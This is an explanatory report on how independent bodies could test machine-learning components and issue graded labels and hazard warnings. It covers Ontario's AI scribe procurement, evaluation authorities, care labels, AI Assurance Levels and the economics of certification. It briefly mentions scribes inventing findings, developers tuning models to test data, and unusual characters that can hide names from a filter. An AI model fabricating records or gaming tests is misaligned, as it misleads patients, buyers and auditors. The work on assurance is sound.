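# Independent Evaluation Authorities and Graded Quality Labels for Machine-Learning Components

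## What it means to certify and grade a machine-learning component

Companies and public bodies now get much of their machine learning from others. A maker of hospital software licenses a speech recogniser, a news archive downloads a model that picks out the names of people and places in text, and a bank puts a general-purpose language model behind its customer-service page. These are all machine-learning components. A component is a trained model, or a part built around one, that someone other than its developer puts into a larger product. Several groups have proposed that independent bodies test such components and publish a quality grade for each, with warnings about the known ways it can cause harm. Electrical goods and buildings have carried broadly similar marks for decades, but buyers of most models still have to rely on the developer's word and whatever tests they can afford to run.

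Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which record conversations between doctors and patients and turn them into medical notes, illustrates the difficulty of certifying a machine-learning component. To choose approved vendors, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder recordings of the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals check the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the scribes from all 20 approved vendors made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

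Supply Ontario had this evidence, but it hardly affected the outcome. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, about 4 per cent, while the vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. A bidder could score zero on accuracy and still reach the overall pass mark of 371. Vendors also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, rightly noted that these results describe tools in use up to summer 2025, and that such tools change quickly. Even so, a doctor could not tell from the list which scribes had invented findings.

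A firm that builds a scribe faces the same problem before it has a finished product, when it chooses a speech recogniser to put inside. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, argued that intelligent systems often go unsold because buyers have no efficient and reliable way to find out what the systems can do. Free components spread anyway, and faster than anyone can examine them one at a time. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, counted about 27.2 million downloads in a single month of 2023 for four variants of RoBERTa, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as name recognition, whereas their own audit of those variants had taken several months.

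### From a test to a certificate

Writers on AI often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) points out. Older industries have a more settled vocabulary, which comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains this vocabulary.

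A laboratory that plays a thousand recorded consultations to a speech recogniser and counts the words it gets wrong has run a test, which in AI is usually called an evaluation. The result is a measurement that nobody has yet judged good enough. An inspector examines the product or its design against requirements, often using professional judgement. An auditor, in ISO's sense, systematically examines records and statements, for instance to see whether the developer had permission to use its training recordings. AI researchers use "audit" more broadly. Chadda and colleagues call their testing of RoBERTa an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to both checking a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices, with access to non-public information.

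ISO calls a statement that a product has met its requirements an "attestation". An attestation issued by the maker is a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps associate with low risks, or with markets where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. An attestation from a body independent of both maker and user is a certification, and that body is the certifier. Accreditation is a formal finding that the certifier itself is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Chadda and colleagues propose an evaluation authority, a trusted organisation that keeps secured tests for a whole product category and runs them on the products that developers submit.

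In Ontario, vendors first attested to their own compliance, and the buyer then ran an accuracy test, with its weak scoring. Nobody independent of both buyer and seller had certified that the notes were accurate. Outside evidence covered only security, and 11 of the 20 approved vendors supplied none of the third-party audit reports or security certificates that Supply Ontario had asked for.

A certifier also needs criteria to certify against. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set beforehand. The certificate's value depends on those criteria. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe.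 They also prefer performance requirements to design requirements. A performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure it must withstand, whereas a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and so rule out a steel pipe that works just as well. For a speech recogniser, a performance requirement could cap the rate of wrong drug names and leave the developer free to choose the training method.

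Certification can be voluntary, as in most proposals in this field, or a legal condition of sale. NTIA treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It considers it impractical to require this for every AI system, because AI will be used in so many products, and it notes the concern that licensing would favour established firms over new ones.

### Labels, grades and hazard warnings

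A label is the short public form of a certificate, needed because few buyers will read an eighty-page test report. In the simplest case, it is a mark that a product either has or lacks. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) takes two American programmes as possible models for AI. ENERGY STAR puts one mark on products that meet its energy-efficiency requirements. LEED, a scheme for environmentally sound buildings, awards four ratings: certified, silver, gold and platinum. Graded certification like LEED's gives buyers some information about how passing products differ.

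The criteria behind a grade matter as much as the number of levels it has. Supply Ontario scored each scribe out of 530, then reduced the score to a simple approval. Publishing the scores would have done little to help doctors, because local presence counted for almost eight times as much as accuracy.

A hazard warning, unlike a low grade, describes a known way in which the product can cause harm and the conditions in which that happens, for example that a speech recogniser confuses certain drug names when two people talk at once. A recogniser might deserve a high grade for its average error rate and still need that warning, because a rare mistake barely changes the average but can injure a patient. The label should also list the conditions of use under which the certificate is valid: the languages covered, the type of input, the software version, and any safeguards that the surrounding product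 must supply.

Inspectors sometimes grade the inspection rather than the product. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues concede that this is not yet feasible. Because the levels measure the audit's thoroughness, a bad product could receive a higher level than a good one. A buyer could easily mistake an unexplained "level 2" on a label for a quality rating.

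UL Solutions, an American testing company, certifies AI-based products under a set of requirements called UL 3115. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that the service currently consists entirely of document review, but in the same interview he spoke of testing how a system responds under different conditions. Both statements can be true if the customer runs the tests and UL Solutions reviews the results. That would be consistent with UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, which lists a review of "design and testing evidence" among the steps. A certificate based on document review may be sound, but it rests on different evidence from one for which the certifier ran the tests.

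Makers also publish documents that resemble labels. A model card briefly describes what a trained model is for, how it scored on various tests and where it does badly. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its creators collected the material and what they think it is suitable for. Both are useful to buyers and certifiers. But a model card's developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to print, and the card usually doesn't claim to meet an outside standard, so it falls short even of a supplier's declaration. *Audit Cards* (2025) extends the format to the evaluation itself, recording facts that a reader also needs to judge a certificate, such as who the auditors were, how much access they had and how they earned their fee.

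### Parts, products and organisations

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification broadly enough to cover an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products. People who build with models need to distinguish between three of the things that can be certified.

| What the certificate covers | Electrical or industrial example | AI example | What it leaves open |
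|---|---|---|---|
| A component | A switch for use inside machinery | A speech recogniser | Whether the finished product uses it within its limits |
| A finished product | A complete control panel | An AI scribe | Other uses and later versions |
| An organisation | A factory's quality-management system | A vendor's information-security system | Whether any particular product performs well |

Certificates for organisations are the easiest to misread. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security, so even if all 20 of Ontario's vendors had produced one, a doctor would have learned nothing from it about wrong drug names.

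Electrical safety certification has long distinguished parts from finished products. Underwriters Laboratories, the organisation behind UL Solutions, has tested electrical equipment since 1894, and McGregor and Hostetler hold it up as a model for AI. Its "UL Listed" mark goes on complete appliances and on equipment ready for installation. Parts get a different mark, a stylised backward "R" joined to a "U", which identifies them as Recognized Components. In guidance for electrical inspectors, UL (2014) compared listed products to cars and recognized components to engines, explaining that a car needs an engine but not every engine suits every car.

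A Recognized Component may be incomplete, or safe only within narrow limits, so it comes with "conditions of acceptability" that the maker of the finished product must respect. UL's example is a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch. Its conditions might allow only a factory to wire the terminals, and require someone to check the gap between live metal and the enclosure after the switch is installed. Use outside the conditions can void the certification, according to UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification*. The maker of the finished product does not have to repeat tests that the part has already passed, but still faces review. NSF, another certifier, describes recognition as covering only some of the standard's requirements and calls for a full evaluation of the part inside the end product.

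Under UL's rules, a control panel that an electrician assembles on site entirely from Recognized Components is still not Listed, because nobody has evaluated the whole panel. Inspectors should treat a product that carries only the component mark as unlisted.

This split matters at least as much for models as for switches. Chadda and colleagues report that Facebook's automated moderation flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in England, as offensive. They suspect that the name-recognition model failed to identify the landmark, or that it succeeded and a separate keyword detector overruled it. Only someone with inside knowledge of the system could tell which. In the second case, a certifier could have correctly given the name-recognition model a top grade, and the product would still have made the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding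 about one component as if it settled the risk of the whole system.

The comparison with switches is inexact in three ways. First, a contactor does one job and the conditions on its use fit on a page, but a general-purpose language model can go into a tutoring program, a legal search tool or a scribe, and nobody can list in advance every use that should be excluded. Second, McGregor and Hostetler observe that developers have moved towards single end-to-end models, which often perform somewhat better than systems of separate modules but are harder to test piece by piece. Third, a switch doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but when customers use a model over the internet, the developer can replace it without any action on their part. Slone therefore limits a UL 3115 certificate to a specific version and use. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically once their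 main assumptions no longer hold.

A further gap, which may be more serious, is that many models will end up in products that no certifier examines. Conditions of acceptability protect people because somebody later checks the finished product against them, and because building inspectors look for the Listing mark. In an unexamined product, the conditions on a component's label are advice to the firm that builds the product, and its customers may never see them. Product-level certification of AI has at least begun. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two UL 3115 certificates, for an energy management system and a smart-building platform.

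### Four tests of whether a label works

A graded label can do well in one respect and badly in another. Whether it works comes down to four tests.

The grade must be accurate. Within the conditions of use, a component with a higher grade should make fewer or less serious errors than one with a lower grade, and a second competent certifier should reach roughly the same result. Ontario's scores would have failed this requirement because of the weights, however good the clinicians' judgements were.

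Readers of a grade must understand what it covers and what it does not, and the second is harder. These readers include the engineer who picks a recogniser, the official who buys the finished scribe and perhaps the doctor who uses it. An engineer who takes a component grade as approval of the whole product has misunderstood the grade, even if it is accurate.

For a graded label to raise quality, makers must improve their products because of it. A rise in average grades is weak evidence of this. Makers may have tuned their models to the test, they may have been improving them anyway, or those with poor components may have stopped applying. Wide adoption, which NTIA cites in favour of both ENERGY STAR and LEED, does not settle the question either.

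Finally, the label must reduce harm. This is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires comparing what happens with the label to what would have happened without it. Better components may not lead to fewer injuries. Under their guidelines, Ontario's doctors should check every note by hand, but the scribes did not make them confirm that they had. A doctor who trusts a high grade might check less carefully, so any remaining errors would be more likely to reach the patient's record.

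## Proposals and prototypes for component testing and graded labels

Each existing proposal covers part of what a graded label needs. Evaluation authorities would run secured tests, but their first prototype gave no grade. Care labels give grades from A to D, though the grades for neural networks come from ranking a handful of models against one another. AI Assurance Levels grade the inspection, which affects how much a reader should trust any result.

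### Evaluation authorities

A developer who gets hold of a model's test data can train the model on them and score highly, even if the model is no better at anything else, whereas a carmaker who knows how a crash test works will still find it very hard to cheat. McGregor and Hostetler therefore argue that independent organisations should keep the data and run the tests as a service. Chadda and colleagues' formal definition of an evaluation authority requires "programmatic" tests, which software runs and scores, so the authority can repeat them on every product in a category. The tests must also be "secured", because a public benchmark stops being a good measure once developers train towards it. The authority uses the tests to set safety standards or scores, which it revises over time.

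Machine-learning competitions already work roughly this way, because the organisers rank entries on data that the competitors never see. McGregor and Hostetler call them forerunners of evaluation authorities, but also cite a failure at ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. In 2015 a research team used sham accounts to query the private test set and tuned its model to the results, and the organisers banned the team.

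In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which began in 2019, competitors built detectors for altered videos using footage that Facebook had filmed and modified itself, but the prize depended on accuracy on videos from real users. The entry that ranked first on Facebook's footage was about 83 per cent accurate on it. On users' videos, its accuracy fell to about 57 per cent and its rank to 905th, while the winner reached only about 65 per cent. An authority therefore has to keep its test data secret and also draw them from the conditions in which people will use the product. Later analysis found that the detectors regularly raised false alarms on people with skin conditions such as vitiligo, and a hazard warning should report errors of this kind.

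To catch such failures, McGregor and Hostetler want the tests to include situations that a product should recognise as outside its range, such as an escalator for a robot that moves around a shopping centre. They would also include difficult cases from just inside the range and reconstructions of past incidents. Amazon's standard test for devices that listen for the word "Alexa" lacked this variety. Most of the speakers had a standard Nebraska accent, and the speech that should not wake the device came largely from radio broadcasters. Devices that did well on the test could still switch on by mistake in response to unusual sounds, or work less well for Black speakers, and a grade based on the test would not have revealed either problem.

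Chadda and colleagues turned the idea into working software called Dyff. They worked at UL's Digital Safety Research Institute and at IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor for the US national-security community. A developer selects a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained models, or uploads a packaged model, which can be closed-source. The software runs the model on the protected data inside the authority's own system, where the developer cannot see the data. It then combines the raw results into a report, and only the broad findings leave the system. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Dyff also stores each submitted system and its settings under a permanent identifier, so that someone can repeat the test on the same version.

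The authority would add tests as failures come to light. Chadda and colleagues give the example of Facebook's failure to flag propaganda about al-Shabaab, an African terrorist group, in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. The team responsible would collect posts that the system should have caught, write a way of scoring them and upload both to the authority. Later versions of the model and rival models would then undergo the same test. But as with Plymouth Hoe, nobody outside Meta, Facebook's owner, knows whether name recognition caused the failure.

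The prototype's one test for language models came from an earlier audit at IQT Labs. In *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph describe how the auditors replaced the characters' names in 13 classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with names from many languages. They then ran a multilingual version of RoBERTa on the altered texts and measured its recall, the share of the names that it found. Borrowing a rule that US courts use in discrimination cases, they counted a difference between languages as bias only if recall was more than a fifth above or below the figure for English names. If the model found 90 of 100 English names, for instance, finding fewer than 72 of 100 Korean names would count as bias.

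The model did not fail on any widely spoken language, but it did fail on Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan and was absent from the model's training data. Calix and Ben-Joseph suspected that the model had trouble with rare character sequences in Saisiyat names. When they added one such sequence (a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe) to names from other languages, recall fell for every language. Adding the common English ending "son" raised recall.

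Passing this test shows less than a buyer might assume. The ratio measures only how evenly a model finds names, so a model that found 50 of 100 English names and 45 of 100 Korean ones would pass. Recall ignores false alarms, so a model that marked every word as a name would score perfectly. Because the test changed only the names in each novel, a good result for Korean names does not mean the model can handle Korean text.

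Chadda and colleagues automated the test and ran it on three name-recognition models from Hugging Face to see which suited particular languages. They presented the results side by side, with notes on the task, the models and the date. They set no pass mark, explaining that for most questions of AI assurance any particular threshold is difficult to defend, and they recommended no model because they did not know the buyer's intended use. They hoped that comparison alone would push developers to compete on safety, as public benchmarks had pushed them to compete on accuracy.

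This restraint is honest, but it leaves the hardest decision to the reader. Supply Ontario had to set a threshold for acceptable scribes and set it badly. To assign graded labels, somebody must decide how many missed names separate a B from a C, and the prototype has no method for deciding this.

The team also tested six versions of ResNet, a family of image classifiers, to check that the software could handle other kinds of model. The versions differ in their number of layers. The test corrupted the images in standard ways, such as blurring, and the report plotted how each version's performance fell as the blur grew stronger. The imagined buyer wanted the smallest version with acceptable robustness, and again had to decide what was acceptable. The two trials show that one system can run secured tests on both language and image models. Neither trial examined whether models that score better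 cause fewer incidents in use.

Secrecy also has a drawback for developers. Chadda and colleagues concede that a report of broad findings may obscure specific ways a model fails. They accept this because a developer who cannot see the failing examples has to fix the general problem instead of patching the examples one by one. McGregor and Hostetler suggest giving developers a substitute dataset to practise on, one that follows the product's written requirements and is independent of the real test.

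### Care labels

Engineers can work from a comparative report, but many users want to use a model without learning how it works. For them, *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposed a label that combines the grades of an energy label with symbols like those on clothing care labels. Each property gets a grade from A (best) to D (worst), and small pictures called badges mark noteworthy properties. A picture of a phone, for instance, identifies a model light enough to run on one. *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) developed the design further, with badges for methods that provide uncertainty estimates or can process a continuous stream of data.

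The label has two parts because programmers can implement a sound method badly. One part covers what theory establishes about the method. The other covers what happens when certification software runs a particular implementation on particular hardware.

Markov random fields, the team's main example, represent how a set of variables depend on one another as a network of points and links. The junction tree algorithm works out exact probabilities from the network, which earns it an A for reliability, but it gets a D for running time and memory because both can grow exponentially as the network becomes more tangled. Loopy belief propagation needs much less time and memory, but it gets a D for reliability because its error has no proven limit. The two labels would let someone who had never heard of either algorithm see this trade-off.

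Ten experts voted on these ratings, and ties went in the method's favour. A method with several parts gets the lowest of their ratings. For example, Markov random fields get a B for usability and loopy belief propagation gets a C, so the two together get a C.

The certification software then checks the implementation against the theory. To check reliability, it computes the true probabilities for an artificial network and compares them with the implementation's answers. To check running time and memory, it measures both on networks of increasing size, from a grid of 2 by 2 points to one of 15 by 15, and finds whether a linear, quadratic or exponential curve fits best. An implementation that behaves as the theory predicts gets a tick. Those in the 2021 trial passed all the checks on running time and memory. The label also shows how much time, memory and energy the implementation used on the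 test machine.

Neural networks, which most current components use, fit this scheme less well. The general mathematical bounds are the same for different types of neural network, so Morik and colleagues could not use them to grade one type above another. Their neural-network labels instead each cover one trained model and one dataset. The upper part contains published figures, simple counts and an estimate of training energy, and the lower part contains measurements. A label for a speech recogniser or a name-recognition model would therefore largely lack the check against a proven guarantee, which is the design's most distinctive feature.

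The label for MobileNetV3-Large, a compact image classifier, shows how the grades come about. The team took four networks that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection, ranked them on each property and divided each ranking into quarters. With only four networks, every property produces one A, one B, one C and one D. The upper part of the label looks like this beside that of another network, ResNet-18:

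| Property | MobileNetV3-Large | Grade | ResNet-18 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled correctly at the first guess | 74.04% | A | 69.76% | B |
| Calculations per photograph | 0.45 billion | A | 3.64 billion | C |
| Parameters (the numbers a model learns) | 5.48 million | A | 11.69 million | B |
| Energy used in training | 35.13 kWh | D | 6.55 kWh | B |

The label makes a trade-off visible. MobileNetV3-Large is the most accurate of the four networks and needs the fewest calculations, but training it took more than five times as much energy as training ResNet-18, because its training used 600 passes through the data instead of 90.

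However, the letters distort the distances between models. On accuracy, ResNet-18 gets its B with 69.76 per cent, third-placed VGG11 would get a C with 69.02 per cent, and AlexNet would get a D with 56.52 per cent. The B and the C are less than one percentage point apart, while the C and the D are 12.5 points apart. Adding a better network to the comparison could also lower the grade of a model that had not changed.

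Without the measurements in the lower part of the label, a buyer who compared only the number of calculations would pick the wrong model for speed. MobileNetV3-Large needs about an eighth as many calculations as ResNet-18, but on the team's processor it took 28 milliseconds per photograph, against 31 for ResNet-18. AlexNet took only 10.5 milliseconds, although it does three times as many calculations as MobileNetV3-Large. Morik and colleagues think this is probably because they used standard software without adjusting it to the hardware.

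The team also tested robustness by corrupting the photographs, making small successive changes to them, and adding noise designed to fool the network. MobileNetV3-Large got As and Bs, and ResNet-18 got Cs and Ds. Morik and colleagues concluded from these grades that nobody should use ResNet-18 where safety is at stake. The grades cannot support that conclusion because they are rankings, and a D means only that a model came last of four. On the corruption test, a network affected as much as AlexNet scores 1.00, and lower is better. ResNet-18 scored 1.02 and MobileNetV3-Large 0.94, so corruption affected the better-graded network nearly as much. Morik and colleagues also advise against neural networks in general for safety-critical work. That advice fits the numbers better, but it means that a buyer with a safety-critical use could ignore the grades.

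Morik and colleagues leave accuracy out of the 2022 version because it depends on the data and no method performs best on every problem. This is reasonable for a general method whose future uses are unknown. But the buyer of a finished component has a specific task in mind, and usually needs to find out first how accurate the component is at that task.

### AI Assurance Levels

The reliability of a test result also depends on the inspectors' access. Brundage and colleagues, including McGregor, designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits that would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope from AAL-2 upwards as the broadest its authors know of in the literature.

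| Level | Duration | What auditors can see and do | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Query several versions of a model, switch safety filters on and off, read selected internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also examine logs and computing records, remove safeguards, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
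| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect the model's internals and any company activity, with extensive continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also check hardware for tampering, use tamper-evident records and make unannounced visits, with several independent teams | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Several million dollars a year |

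Auditors can make different claims at each level. After an AAL-1 audit, they might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but they could have missed an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, they could report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed both that it followed its release procedure and that the model they tested was the one customers were using. Auditors would expect to detect most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3 and above.

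The levels have had little testing in practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, citing early pilots, and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They gave uncertain dates in 2027 for the two higher levels, provided that significant investment began soon. Beyond the pilots, the framework draws on precedents such as financial auditing and arms-control treaty verification. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits, was planning its own pilots but did not aim to become the auditor.

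Few developers of a free name-recognition model would pay $300,000 for an audit. But a component label could apply the same principle at almost no cost by stating whether the certifier ran the tests itself, watched the developer run them, or only read the results.

Brundage and colleagues warn of abstraction errors, in which a sound finding about one part misleads about the whole. These errors are a more basic objection to component grades. A company may show auditors its best-behaved system while running a riskier one elsewhere. It may change a filter, a connected tool or the model's standing instructions after the test, so that the same model behaves differently. It may protect its public service well but leave the trained model vulnerable to theft. The most awkward problem for component labels is that safe parts do not always make a safe product. A model that refuses harmful requests in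 a chat may still enable harm inside software that links it to a series of other tools. Strong controls may also keep a model with worrying tendencies from doing much damage.

This objection is much weaker against using grades to choose components. An engineer comparing three name-recognition models wants to know which one misses the fewest names, and a test of the models alone can settle that. The engineer still has to test the finished product afterward.

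In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment in which outside assessors interview people involved at every stage, from managers to users, and rate both how an organisation built its system and the results. They applied it to a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their opinion. The assessment revealed problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better development process leads to a better system, which they say would take long studies across many fields. A good rating for an organisation's process is therefore weak evidence about how often its product makes mistakes.

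### A specimen label for a name-recognition model

The following label is an illustration. The model, its scores and the dates are fictional, but the hazard comes from Calix and Ben-Joseph's audit.

| Item | Specimen entry (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Component | NameFinder |
| Version | 2.3, permanent identifier NF-0417 |
| Task | Marks the names of people in English text |
| Grade | B, on a scale from A to D. For each group of names listed below, the model found at least 90 of every 100 names, and at least 90 of every 100 items it marked were names. |
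| Languages tested | English text only, containing names of English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian origin |
| Hazard warning | Misses many names that contain unusual sequences of characters, including Saisiyat names from Taiwan. A product that uses this component to search or sort records may overlook people with such names. Adding unusual characters to an ordinary name can also hide it. |
| Conditions of use | For novels and similar edited prose, not social media posts. Do not rely on it alone to find or exclude a person. The maker of the finished product must test it with the kinds of names its users have. |
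| Basis of the grade | The certifier ran the model on withheld data. It did not inspect the developer or any finished product. |
| Tested | 1 December 2026 |
| Expires | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the model changes or the certifier adds a test after an incident |

The grade uses fixed thresholds, so a new competitor cannot turn this B into a C. It also accounts for false alarms, which recall does not measure. The figure of 90 is arbitrary, and a real authority would have to justify it for a particular use, which Chadda and colleagues declined to do.

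Listing the languages matters because performance varies so much between them. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) collects 36 hand-annotated sets of text in 52 languages and compares five language models, none of which was best in every language. An average across languages would hide the failure on Saisiyat names. Taking the lowest result, as Morik and colleagues do with the parts of a method, would give NameFinder a D, which would not help a buyer with mostly Russian names. The specimen instead restricts the grade to the listed groups and puts the known exception in the warning. This only works if the certifier chooses the list, since a developer would be tempted to leave out languages its model handles badly.

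The wording of the hazard warning needs as much care as the grade. The specimen describes the kind of name that causes trouble, what the model does with it and who could be harmed, so the maker of a recruitment product can see at once that the warning applies. A warning such as "May be biased against some languages" would be accurate but too vague for an engineer to act on.

Such precision conflicts with the secrecy an evaluation authority depends on. If a warning quoted the failing names, developers could train on them, and if it printed the troublesome characters, people could use them to get a name past a filter. Calix and Ben-Joseph published theirs, so there is little left to protect in this case. For a newly discovered weakness, the certifier could publish a general description and give the exact characters in confidence to the firms that build products with the component.

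## Economic theory of grades and certifiers

A certifier may leave examples of failures off a label to protect its test. Economists have found other reasons for certifiers to publish less than they know, most of which depend on which makers apply for certification and who pays for it.

### Buyers who cannot see quality

The theory starts from George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers know how good their cars are, buyers know only the average, and nobody offers a warranty or has a reputation to protect. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a car is worth its quality to the owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of 50, only owners who value their cars at 50 or less will sell. The average quality of those cars is 25, which makes them worth 37.5 on average to buyers, so buyers refuse to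 pay 50. The same happens at every lower price, so nobody trades.

The argument that sellers withdraw good products when buyers offer only an average price does not fully apply to software. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so the maker of a good speech recogniser has little reason to withdraw it at that price. The harm occurs earlier, during development, because the maker has less reason to spend another six months improving the recognition of drug names if buyers won't be able to tell.

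*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the problem of unequal information to AI, drawing on management research instead of a formal model. It separates "credence" attributes, which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information. How often an Ontario AI scribe records the wrong drug is a credence attribute, while whether its vendor edited the notes before submitting them is a Potemkin attribute, because testing the scribe would not reveal any editing.

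Cihon and colleagues want assessors to collect their own evidence and to keep assessing after the certificate is issued. They also want failure to have serious consequences for the maker. But they warn that too burdensome an assessment may deter makers who would have passed from applying.

### One pass mark or five bands

Take 100 speech recognisers with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Assume for now that one number captures quality, that a certifier tests every recogniser accurately and for free, and that buyers understand the scheme and pay one unit of money for each point of quality they expect.

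| What buyers see | What they infer about quality | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 for every product | 29 points |
| Pass or fail, with the mark at 60 | 80 for a pass, 30 for a fail | 15 points |
| Five equal bands | 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 | 6 points |
| The exact score | The score | 0 |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the buyers' estimate and the true quality.)

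Finer grades inform buyers better in this example, but they do not always give makers a stronger reason to improve. With a pass mark of 60, a maker at 58 who gains two points raises the buyers' estimate from 30 to 80. A maker at 62 gains nothing by improving and could let quality slip to 60 without penalty, while a maker at 15 is probably too far below the mark to try. With five bands, the maker at 15 can aim for 20 and the maker at 62 can aim for 80, but crossing a boundary raises the buyers' estimate by only 20 points, rather than 50.

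The net effect depends on the cost of improvement. Suppose each extra point costs 2 and buyers' estimates stay as they are in the table. Reaching the pass mark is worth 50, which justifies up to 25 points of improvement, so the 25 makers between 35 and 60 climb to the pass mark and the other 75 do nothing. With bands, moving up a band is worth 20, which justifies up to 10 points of improvement, so the 40 makers in the upper halves of the four lower bands improve. More makers improve than under the pass mark, but by smaller amounts, and average quality across the market rises by 2 points instead of about 3. Exact scores would produce no improvement, because each point earns 1 and costs 2. If each point cost only 0.5, exact scores would lead every maker to improve to 100, while the 40 makers already above the pass mark would still have no reason to improve under pass/fail.

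With 25 makers bunched at exactly 60, the average quality of a passing recogniser would be about 72 instead of 80. Buyers would eventually adjust to this, which would change the reward for passing.

### Why voluntary schemes publish less

The ranking in the table also depends on every maker taking part. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) model makers who choose whether to apply. They assume that makers know their own quality and cannot change it, that applying costs every maker the same, and that the certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform the public.

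Suppose applying costs 40 in the example. Under exact scores, a maker at 80 would net 40 by applying, which equals the average quality of everyone below 80. Makers below 80 therefore stay out, and buyers know only that these 80 of the 100 recognisers average 40. With a pass mark at 60, buyers estimate the quality of a recogniser that passes at 80, so a maker at 61 nets 40 by applying and 30 by staying out. All 40 makers who can pass therefore apply. Buyers learn more from the pass mark than from exact scores, with a typical error of 15 points instead of 21.

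An "honors" scheme does better still. If the certifier gives a plain pass to scores between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores only above 80, the typical error falls to about 10. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that whenever applying costs something, the most informative scheme is either pass/fail or honors, never exact scores for all who apply. If good products are common and bad ones rare, with numbers rising in proportion to quality, exact scoring attracts no applicants once applying costs more than 33, whereas pass/fail can still attract them at costs up to 67.

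This is a problem for voluntary labels that run from A to D, because makers can decline to pay for a D. At a cost of 40, no maker below 60 would apply for one of the five bands, so buyers would never see the three lowest. A mandatory scheme can avoid this, as when a city requires every restaurant to post its hygiene grade. Existing labels fit the prediction. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five that gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels were finely graded.

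LEED's four ratings for buildings are harder to explain this way, but several levels can be the best choice when buyers already expect more of some makers than of others. A silver rating may be worth the application cost for an unknown firm but not for one with a strong reputation. The market for AI components looks similar, with a few famous developers and many obscure ones.

A profit-seeking certifier may tell buyers even less. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) considered a monopoly certifier that chooses what to reveal about sellers who know their own quality. In a class of such markets, its best choice is to reveal only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that this is profitable because, if all but the very worst products pass, buyers assume that a product without the mark is among the worst. On the scale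 used here, a certified recogniser would be worth 50 to buyers and an uncertified one close to nothing, so makers would pay a fee of up to about 50 for a mark that carries almost no information. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Developers of AI components often do not know how good their product is until somebody tests it. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) model this situation in *Certification Design with Common Values*. In their model, a profit-maximising certifier leaves only some sellers informed about their quality, and only part of the information reaches buyers. When a certificate is missing, buyers therefore cannot tell whether the developer had a bad result or no result.

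### Rejections that nobody sees

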